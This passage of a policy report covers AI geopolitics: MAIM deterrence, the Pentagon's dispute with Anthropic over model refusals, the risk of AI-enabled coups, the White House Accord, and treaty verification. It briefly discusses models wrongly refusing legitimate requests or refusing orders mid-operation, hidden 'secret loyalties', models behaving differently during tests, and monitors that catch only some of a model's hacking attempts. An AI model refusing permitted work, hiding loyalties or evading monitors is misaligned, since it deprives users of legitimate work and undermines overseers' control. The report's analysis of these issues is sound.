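Hendrycks and Khoja think the targets are more fragile than this. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to be built underground easily. A powerful state could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Developers could protect themselves better, but only by spending time and money they would rather spend on getting ahead.

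Much depends on whether a delay is enough. If an attack destroyed 80% of a developer's computing power, training that would have taken six months would take thirty, unless the developer could replace its chips before then. Hendrycks and Khoja would regard the two extra years as a success, since they only want to gain time. A government that thinks its survival is at stake may want more than a delay, and may look for a target whose destruction would do more lasting damage.

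Abecassis would rather have states use the threat earlier, to deter each other from making the most advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres. Chip factories and data centres are much easier to watch than research. But states would then have to give up many of the benefits of advanced AI, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hoped to keep.

### The temptation to strike first

RAND's three researchers worried most about how MAIM would affect a crisis. Each side would examine the other's progress with near-paranoid intensity, and the researchers feared this could create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each side would have a reason to act early, on weak evidence, because a rival that reached superintelligence might be able to block any later attack.

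Rendall and colleagues add that AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so two governments could look at the same facts and disagree about who is stronger. Secret cyberattacks would make this worse, because one government might confidently enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its systems. Delaney notes that an attack may also look more serious than the attacker intended, because the economy and the armed forces depend on the same data centres.

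Hendrycks and Khoja accept many of these dangers but blame the race to superintelligence for them. Without agreed rules, a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might give up on sabotage and choose preventive war. They argue that MAIM gives frightened governments an option short of war. Rehman and colleagues call the threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this describes a bid for total dominance better than an attempt to stop one.

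They are right that the fear would exist without MAIM, but an official doctrine could still increase it. A government that has publicly promised to attack under certain conditions looks weak if it doesn't, and its rival has to prepare for an attack that might otherwise never have come. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* treats the leader as a possible aggressor too, since it might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI for itself.

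### Protecting the targets instead

Mazarr's proposal, "Resilient Equilibrium", is nearly the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each would spread out, hide and defend its own so that a first strike would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, likewise proposes deterring conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient, an approach inspired by what steadied the nuclear rivalry.

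The two camps disagree about what a state most needs to fear. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, sooner in some fields than others, so that no country ever gets the chance to dominate the rest. If he is right, leaving data centres vulnerable only invites an attack. But if one country could suddenly leap ahead, protecting its data centres would leave its rivals no way to stop it short of war. A government would have to start fortifying or dispersing its data centres years before it knew which of these situations it faced.

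*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) concentrates on reducing foreign governments' fear of the United States. They may be tempted into preventive conflict if they think it would use powerful AI to threaten their countries' survival, so Washington could try to convince them that it wouldn't. Doing so would reduce *L* in the credibility test. If Beijing expected to lose 15 points from an American success instead of 100, even the cyberattack would no longer be worthwhile, because 7.5 is less than 9.5. Delaney mentions that Washington could make such a promise more believable by designing American AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but he suspects it wouldn't want to restrict itself that much. The other way to reduce the fear is an agreement that both sides can verify.

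### How likely is it?

Some early readers of *Superintelligence Strategy* complained that it presented as inevitable what its authors wanted to happen. Delaney separates the prediction from the recommendation. For the prediction to come true, he thinks three things have to happen, and he assigns each a probability on the assumption that the ones before it have happened:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
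- China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
- The United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60%).

The chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. These probabilities are one researcher's judgements. Raising each by ten percentage points gives 39%, and lowering each by ten gives 15%. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) discusses a similar arrangement and expresses uncertainty about whether it is likely or would be stable.

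If the first two steps happen and the third doesn't, China will have attacked American AI projects and the United States will have refused to give way. On Delaney's figures, the chance of that is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17%. It needn't mean nuclear war, since the United States might repair the damage and carry on, but it is a large risk to accept for a 25% chance of a slowdown. Whether to accept it depends on how dangerous an unrestrained race would be. Someone who thinks researchers have almost no chance of making superintelligence safe without a long delay may prefer even a scheme that risks war.

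Mazarr observed that neither the United States nor China "seems to be thinking this way". American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there, while most reports on China suggested that its experts expected a gradual competition. The policies Trump and Hegseth announced in 2026 were mainly about adopting AI faster and keeping American models under control. Hendrycks and Khoja note that military hackers routinely prepare attacks on rivals' technology. Either country may therefore have secret plans to sabotage the other's AI projects, but such plans can't deter a rival that doesn't know about them.

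## Who decides when private companies build the technology?

In the United States, private companies own the frontier models, although strategists who compare AI projects to missile programmes often write as if governments ran the projects. The Pentagon therefore has to get much of its AI from companies that can refuse to supply it. It can buy the technology, put pressure on a supplier that rejects its terms, or take over development itself, and by December 2026 it had tried the first two.

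### What the Pentagon bought in 2025

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI two-year contracts worth up to $200 million each, as Bowden (2025) reported in *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*. Officials disclosed very little about the work. The military news site Task & Purpose noted that they promised to address "critical national security challenges" without saying what these were.

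The Intercept (2026) later obtained contract documents through a freedom of information lawsuit. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies were to join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, and Google was to lead seminars on responsible AI. The Pentagon hoped this work would allow "iterative refinement" of frontier models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. It was therefore paying for some influence over future models as well as access to existing ones.

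The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models, so that the Pentagon could "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, has criticised companies for deciding how much risk is acceptable. In comments republished by the institute, she objected that this arrangement was a conflict of interest and called for independent assessments instead. The Pentagon had a good reason to ask the companies, since nobody knows more about an unreleased model than its developer. But a company that predicts a serious danger may lose a sale, so officials should have someone else check its forecasts.

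The Intercept reported that the Pentagon also asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". Developers train models to refuse some requests, and models sometimes refuse legitimate ones by mistake. For example, staff might make 10,000 requests a day, ten of which the model should refuse. If it refuses nine of those ten and 1% of the rest, it blocks about 100 legitimate requests a day. Retraining might cut that to ten but leave the model refusing only five of the ten bad requests. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm could come from answering four more bad requests a day.

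A company can therefore limit military use through its contract or through the model's training. Both became important in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

### Anthropic's two limits

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in March 2025 under a special policy for government users. That September, it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

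The company argued that current models were too unreliable to make lethal decisions on their own. It also worried about the effect of AI surveillance on civil liberties. These limits mattered more because Claude was then the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems. In January 2026 American forces used Claude in the raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon claimed that an Anthropic executive raised concerns afterwards, which the company denied. Officials told Axios that the military could not argue with a supplier about individual uses (*Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, 2026).

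The same month, as part of his new AI strategy, Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes most of the dates that follow from a later court opinion:

- **24 February:** Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until 27 February to accept an "all lawful uses" term.
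- **26 February:** Anthropic refused.
- **27 February:** Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk and that military contractors had to cut commercial ties with it.
- **3 March:** Hegseth made the formal determination, and Anthropic received notice the next day.
- **6 March:** The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

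Before applying the label, Hegseth had also proposed using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies accept and prioritise orders for national defence. It is unclear whether the law could force a company to retrain a model or change its terms of use, and Hegseth didn't test it. The two threats were also contradictory, because using the act implied that the armed forces couldn't do without Claude, while the label implied that it was too dangerous for them to keep.

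The Pentagon soon signed an agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, as Metz (2026) recounts in *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI*. An OpenAI researcher, giving his personal view in Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, wrote that the contract banned domestic mass surveillance, including the analysis of data bought from commercial brokers, and banned the use of OpenAI's models to direct lethal autonomous weapons. OpenAI could add its own safeguards and send its own engineers, and for the time being it would not work with the Pentagon's intelligence agencies.

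On this account, OpenAI got limits much like those Anthropic had insisted on. But OpenAI published only excerpts of the contract, and small differences in wording could matter a lot. The researcher thought the ban on autonomous weapons was a small concession, because a drone that must keep working when its signals are jammed can't depend on a large model in a distant data centre. He acknowledged that the agreement didn't rule out mass surveillance of foreigners, and that OpenAI's models might eventually help people select targets.

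In May the Pentagon announced agreements for classified work with seven companies: Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX, Nvidia, Reflection and OpenAI. *Pentagon Signs AI Deals With Google, Amazon, and OpenAI Raising Privacy Fears* (Hashim, 2026) reports that some of the contracts require human oversight. The Pentagon said it wanted to avoid "AI vendor lock", meaning dependence on one supplier. Having several suppliers also makes one company's refusal less of a restraint on the military.

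### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had used two laws to label Anthropic a risk, so the company had to challenge the designations in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended one in March and struck it down in August. In September, a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other by two votes to one.

The difference comes largely from the wording of the laws, as the law-firm analysis in Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains:

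| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A military procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier need a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Why did Hegseth act? | Largely to punish the company for its public criticism | Because the company refused a contract term |
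| Did the lack of advance notice matter? | Yes, it violated due process | No, it would not have changed the decision |
| Result | A permanent ban on enforcing the designation | The Pentagon may keep Anthropic out of its contracts |

Lin called the government's measures "illegal and baseless". MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she found Anthropic had no backdoor access to models in national security systems, and that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She also noted that officials had kept talking to the company about using Mythos, its model for finding software flaws, which would be odd if they feared sabotage.

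The D.C. Circuit majority considered what Claude might do after the Pentagon installed it. Government lawyers presented evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the Pentagon feared deaths if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that a risk under the 2018 law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

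A defence secretary could make a similar case against any other leading developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the 2018 law also required malicious intent. But a model that fails in combat is dangerous whatever its designer intended, and Congress wrote "any person" into the law.

The two courts also disagreed about why Hegseth acted, although they had essentially the same record. Lin relied on public comments by Trump and Hegseth and on an internal Pentagon memo that cited Anthropic's dealings with the press as a reason to raise its risk level, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. This is strong evidence that criticism played some part, but the contract dispute could still have been the main cause.

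Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government urged the judges on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. There was no clear public sign of a decision by early December. Until the court decides, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but it can't enforce the broader designation that Lin struck down. Other federal agencies can still use Claude.

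Anthropic has kept its limits despite the pressure, and the Pentagon hasn't softened either. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, yet its shares closed 17% above their offer price when it joined the stock market on 19 November. The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk and that a federal appeals court had confirmed it, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The court had decided only that Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, which is a lower standard.

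### Should a supplier be able to say no?

The Pentagon's case is partly about democracy. Americans can vote out the president who commands the armed forces and the Congress that writes the laws limiting him, but not the head of an AI company. If each company set its own limits, what the military could do would vary with its suppliers and might change whenever one of them got a new chief executive. People who admire Anthropic's limits might dislike the next company's. A firm that hoped to sell in China, for instance, could refuse to let its model help defend Taiwan.

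There is also a practical argument that a model might refuse an order in the middle of an operation, whereas a manufacturer can't stop a missile from firing once the Navy has bought it. Michael also argued that a supplier whose terms ban weapons development is of little use to a department whose other suppliers make weapons. He described Anthropic's terms as banning battlefield management as well, which would make them much broader than the two limits the company says it kept.

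Anthropic was refusing to provide a service, and the Pentagon could still build autonomous weapons with another company's model. Engineers who know how a model fails are well placed to say that it isn't ready to kill people without supervision. A firm that sells it for that purpose anyway shares responsibility for the result. A company that states its limits before signing a contract also gives the buyer time to look for another supplier.

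"Any lawful use" is also a weaker limit than it sounds. No American statute bans fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can change its own 2012 directive on them. Government agencies have bought Americans' location records and other personal data from brokers without a warrant, and AI makes it much easier to combine these records into a profile of each person. If the law does not yet address a use of AI, a contract for all lawful uses leaves the decision to the executive branch alone. The argument from democracy would be stronger if Congress had voted on these uses.

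Both sides can be right as long as a refusal only ends a contract. Anthropic can then keep its limits, the Pentagon can buy from someone else, and voters can judge the policy. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier. Punishing the company's other business needs a further justification. The best available is that a contractor might build Claude into a weapon without the Pentagon realising, and a refusal by the model deep inside the software would then be hard to trace. That could justify keeping Claude out of military systems, as the surviving designation does, but not telling contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, as Hegseth did in February.

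### The case for a government project

If the government built frontier models itself, it wouldn't have to negotiate with a supplier over their use. Mark Beall has urged Washington to prepare for nationalisation as an emergency option. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the AI consultancy Gladstone AI, sets out the security case for a government-led effort.

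The Harrises interviewed more than 100 people, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. They concluded that private laboratories could not protect themselves against a determined foreign state. One attack they discussed would cost about $20,000 and could disable a $2 billion data centre for at least six months. Data centres also depend on Chinese components, which could contain hidden weaknesses. A government can vet staff, guard sites and use its intelligence agencies to find spies, while a company has fewer powers and loses ground to competitors if it slows to improve security.

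There is also a democratic argument for government control. If superintelligence could decide the balance of power, elected officials may have a better claim to control it than a handful of executives do. This extends the Pentagon's argument against Anthropic from the use of a model to its creation.

The main objection is the risk of a coup, which Katzke and Futerman also raised. A president who wants to seize power normally needs thousands of soldiers and civil servants to obey, and many of them may refuse. AI could replace those people. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought advise governments to avoid centralising AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. For any project that does go ahead, and for powerful AI more generally, they propose safeguards:

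- Developers should train models to refuse to help with a coup, and write the same rule into government contracts.
- Independent auditors should examine models and their training data for "secret loyalties", hidden instructions to serve one person or group.
- Several institutions should have access to the most capable systems, so that no small group has them to itself.
- Congress should employ people with enough technical knowledge to supervise the work.
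- The armed forces should buy AI from more than one provider, and no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup.

The first conflicts directly with a demand for minimal refusals. A model that would refuse to help with a coup could also refuse a lawful order it misunderstood, which is the danger the D.C. Circuit majority described. The Pentagon and its critics would have to agree on a short list of requests that a model must always refuse, then test whether the model refuses them and whether it wrongly refuses lawful orders.

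The other safeguards depend on officials following procedures when they are in a hurry. Congress had required the Pentagon to notify a supplier and let it respond, but in the Anthropic dispute Hegseth skipped that step, and the D.C. Circuit called the omission harmless. A secret project would give courts and companies even fewer chances to object. A government with several suppliers at least has to persuade one of them, and the suppliers' employees can resign and take their knowledge elsewhere.

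The effect of a single project on the race is less clear. Merging the American laboratories would end the competition between them, and in the 2013 Oxford model fewer teams usually meant less danger. But Katzke and Futerman expect rivals to see such a project as a threat to their survival, and China might respond with one of its own. The government could get some of the security benefits without a takeover by guarding private data centres and setting standards for staff vetting. It would still have to bargain with the companies over how it used the models.

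### The White House Accord

Trump took nearly the opposite approach when he signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies on 29 September 2026, four days after the D.C. Circuit's ruling. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Amodei for Anthropic.

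Each company promised to take four steps:

1. Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop them from hacking into systems.
2. Give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and to fix any problems.
3. Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls.
4. Put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing the work.

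Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord has no legal force, and the signatories wrote only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology develops. Amodei called the accord "a start". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) compares it to the voluntary commitments that President Biden obtained from AI companies in 2023, and notes that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill with many of the same principles.

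The promise of outside audits is an improvement on leaving companies to test their own models. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. An auditor also checks whether a company's controls operate "as intended", so an alarm designed to catch half of a model's attempts to break into other systems is operating as intended if it catches half. Audit results will therefore depend heavily on the standards the companies have promised to develop together.

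On 3 December officials met the companies to set dates, according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will "aim" to have their board committees meet by the same January date. The four steps do not require a company to publish its auditor's findings, or settle whether it may refuse a military use that the government considers lawful.

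## Could states agree to slow down, and should they?

The White House Accord sets no limit on how fast companies may develop AI. Dario Amodei, who signed it for Anthropic, had called for a slowdown seventeen days earlier, on 12 September 2026, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote, as quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate. A letter, "Pacing the Frontier", took up the same theme. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed Amodei, but the Trump administration refused.

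### What the administration refused

Trump called opposition to AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy" and argued that American restrictions would help China. Troy Meink, the Secretary of the Air Force, said that staying ahead in AI was probably one of the country's most important military and economic tasks, and that it must not lose the race. The Hungarian newspaper Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt* took his remarks from Politico. Cameron Stanley, a senior technology official at the Pentagon, told a Washington audience on 23 September that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach".

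Stanley's objection about unilateral disarmament applies to some proposals more than others. On the day Stanley spoke, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development until safeguards were in place, and an American law can't bind Chinese laboratories. But Sanders had also asked Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a pause together, and Amodei wanted global cooperation. A mutual limit, like a nuclear treaty, would not be unilateral disarmament because it would bind both sides.

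The proposals would also largely leave alone the uses of AI that the officials were defending. Stanley's examples were faster contracting, better intelligence and logistics, and GenAI.mil, which he said up to two million people were using each week. The armed forces could keep using today's models under a limit on training more capable ones. They would lose out only where a more capable model would matter a great deal, as it might in cyberwarfare. Senator Richard Blumenthal responded to the Pentagon by warning that a runaway AI could break into the Pentagon's systems as easily as anyone else's.

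Amodei's company was one of the leaders, so a slowdown might also have protected its position. The arguments therefore have to stand without him.

### The case for restraint

The simplest argument for slowing down is that safety researchers need time. They can't yet tell reliably whether a model that behaves well in tests will behave well elsewhere, and companies replace each model before anyone understands it. Opponents answer that researchers need advanced models to study, because some faults, such as behaving differently during a test, appear only in capable systems. A pause could also lead to a sudden jump in the size of training runs. If developers kept buying chips and their stock doubled every year, they could begin runs eight times as large on the day a three-year pause ended. A limit on chips would reduce the jump, and researchers still have plenty to learn from existing models.

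Each country could also gain from the other's restraint, because a system that escapes human control might harm Americans and Chinese alike. Alexandr Wang, who helped write the proposal for MAIM and is now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari shared his essay and called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

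A slowdown that both sides could check would weaken the temptation to attack a rival's project before it succeeded, but the agreement would also create new ways for a crisis to start. If inspectors found an undeclared data centre in one country, the other country's government would have to decide whether its rival had made a clerical error or begun a secret attempt to build superintelligence. The closer AI was to superintelligence when development stopped, the less time that government would have to find out. This is a reason to stop early, even though the evidence of danger would be weaker then.

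### The case against it

Many people doubt that the danger is great enough to justify a slowdown. Trump told the summit in Shenzhen in November that AI was "almost completely good", though it had "some bad elements". Supporters of restraint reply that a government can't undo a loss of control, so it shouldn't wait for proof. One compromise would be for states to develop the means of inspection now and slow down only if tests revealed particular abilities. It would be difficult to choose a warning sign that appeared early enough.

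Delay would also postpone whatever good AI can do. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.7% of everyone alive. Even if superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, which is an extremely generous assumption, someone who cared only about people living now should accept a year's delay if it lowered the risk of human extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, the threshold would be about 0.07 points. Nick Bostrom, who also counted people who might live in the distant future, argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that lowering the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. On either view, the lost benefits are a strong objection to a delay only if it doesn't make AI safer.

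Critics of a slowdown also fear that an agency able to inspect every large data centre and decide who may train a model might abuse that power, and that a freeze would favour the companies already ahead. Supporters can reply that the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects reactors without owning any, and that the winner of a race to superintelligence would have far more power than an inspector. This last argument is good only if the race would produce a single dominant winner, which it may not do if AI improves gradually.

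The strongest objection to slowing down is that a rival may cheat or refuse to take part. In the stag hunt described earlier, a state should hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. If the United States paused and China did not, Americans would be exposed to any dangerous system China built and have no say in its design. The case for a limit that both countries can verify is therefore much stronger than the case for pausing alone, but it depends on how reliably they can verify it.

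### How good would the checking have to be?

Perfect verification is unnecessary, because a state has to weigh the gains from cheating against the chance of getting caught. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a state got 5 by racing alone, 3 if both sides held back and 1 if both raced. Suppose that exposing a cheat starts an open race. If *c* is the chance of catching the cheat in time, cheating is worth

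5(1 − *c*) + *c*, or 5 − 4*c*.

This is less than 3 when *c* is more than 50%. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 5, inspectors would need a chance above 75%. Leaders who believe that superintelligence brings lasting dominance will therefore be the hardest to hold to an agreement and the least willing to trust one.

### Counting battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships that none of them could easily afford. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised the other delegations by naming the ships that each navy should scrap. The treaty they signed in February 1922, together with France and Italy, set these limits on the total weight of each navy's battleships and battlecruisers:

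| Country | Limit in tons | Share, with the United States at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.7 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.7 |

No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions the five navies agreed to build none for ten years.

The treaty had no inspectors, but battleships were hard to hide. Each took years to build in one of a few known shipyards, and foreign officers could see it once it went to sea. In the negotiations, Japan wanted 70% of the American tonnage, but American codebreakers were reading its telegrams and learned that it would settle for 60%. Japan accepted that figure, and in return the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands.

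The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but not how many a navy could build, so the rivalry soon moved to building cruisers of exactly that size. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited the number of American, British and Japanese cruisers. Some designers cheated on weight, which is harder to judge than number. In 1936, for example, the British found that the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* was too heavy when it needed repairs at Gibraltar.

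The treaty system ended for political reasons. Many Japanese officers had always considered the ratio an insult, and they gained influence as Japan expanded into China. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice the treaty required, and it left the talks on a replacement when the other powers refused to grant it equality. It then built the *Yamato*, the heaviest battleship in history, behind screens. Foreign intelligence services knew Japan was building a large new ship but badly underestimated the size of its guns.

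Still, the treaty had prevented a battleship race for about fourteen years, and Japan's notice meant everyone knew the restraint was ending. For AI, the closest equivalent to a battleship is a large data centre. A limit on training runs would encourage developers to seek progress elsewhere, just as the limit on battleships led navies to build cruisers. The ratio would also be a problem, because a freeze would keep China behind. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said talks are complicated because China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

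### A ban that nobody checked

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Almost every country has joined, but the convention has no inspectors or routine way to check compliance. Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because the United States had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones.

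The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Within about two years it had created Biopreparat, an organisation that made weapons under cover of civilian research and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. After the Soviet Union collapsed, outside scientists were finally able to show that the victims had lived and worked in a narrow band downwind of the laboratory.

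Most of what foreign governments learned about Biopreparat came from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, seventeen years after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Ken Alibek, its deputy head, left for the United States in 1992 and said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The treaty gave the two sides no way to check on each other, so compliance by one did not reassure the other.

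Inspections would have been difficult in any case, because the tanks that grow bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of companies and of American defences against germs. AI developers would make the same complaints. A training run is harder to hide than a fermenter, but stopping one leaves no visible evidence such as an empty shipyard. Outsiders also can't tell by looking at a chip whether it is being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions.

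### What inspectors could see

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by Scher and colleagues that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025, is the most detailed proposal for an AI treaty. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs using more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twenty times the proposed limit, so companies could not train new models even of that size. People could keep using existing models.

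The draft would also require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100s. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second and might average 40% of that during training, so sixteen would take about five years to reach the limit.

Checking such a treaty would require several methods, because each has gaps:

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
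| Counting chips as factories make them | How many new AI chips exist and who bought them | Smuggled chips, chips sold earlier and factories outside the agreement |
| Satellite images and electricity records | Large data centres | Small sites, and what any site is computing |
| Inspections and monitoring devices | Whether declared chips took part in a forbidden run | Undeclared chips, and training disguised as normal use |
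| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects, research and intentions | Projects whose staff are loyal or afraid |

Counting chips is the easiest part of verifying an agreement, since very few factories can make the best ones. But a count can miss smuggled chips, and smugglers took an estimated 100,000 to China in one year. That many H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ calculations in about a month, but they would draw roughly 140 megawatts, so a data centre holding them all would be hard to hide. A thousand chips would need only about 1.4 megawatts, as much as many factories use, but would take about eight years to finish the same run.

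Inspectors also have to find out what the declared chips are doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to see whether the results matched the snapshots. Inspectors could check only a random sample of chips. If a developer had used 1% of its chips for a forbidden run, checking 300 would catch at least one about 95% of the time, because the chance of missing them all is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

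Sampling works only on chips that inspectors know about. Training has also become harder to tell from ordinary use, because developers now do much of it by having a model attempt tasks and rewarding its successes. Most of that work is generating answers, which is also what a model does for customers.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check whether states are keeping an agreement, including security features built into chips, separate devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. They think states could eventually combine these to check each other with confidence, but some of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't been tested against anyone determined to cheat.

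Several imperfect methods can be enough if they fail for different reasons. Three independent methods that each have a 40% chance of catching a violation have a 78% chance together, well above the 50% in the first example. But if the violation happens at a secret site and two of the methods work only at declared sites, the chance falls to 40% and cheating becomes worthwhile. Finding undeclared chips therefore matters more than improving the devices that monitor declared ones.

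Whistleblowers are probably the best protection against a secret project, as they were against Biopreparat. A frontier laboratory needs hundreds of skilled people, any of whom could reveal such a project. MIRI's draft would protect those who do. But Pasechnik defected only after seventeen years, and the parties to an AI agreement might have to detect a violation within months.

### When training gets cheaper

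Any fixed limit on computing also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued for 32 months, a developer could get the results of a run of 10²⁶ calculations with a sixteenth as many. The thousand hidden chips would then need about six months instead of eight years.

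The coalition could lower its limits every year, but it would eventually have to monitor small companies, universities and perhaps home computers. MIRI's draft therefore also bans some research, including work on more efficient training. Such a ban would be far more intrusive than counting chips, because a researcher can have an idea anywhere, and governments would be telling scientists what they may not study. A limit on computing might slow this research even without a ban, since testing a new method properly often takes a large experiment.

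Scher and colleagues believe the agreement they propose could have worked with the technology of 2025, but they concede that new methods of development could make it less effective and that no government was ready to sign it. If they are right, a limit on computing would be most useful if adopted soon, and its main benefit would be giving researchers time to make AI safer. The United States and China have so far agreed to much less.

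### What governments have agreed

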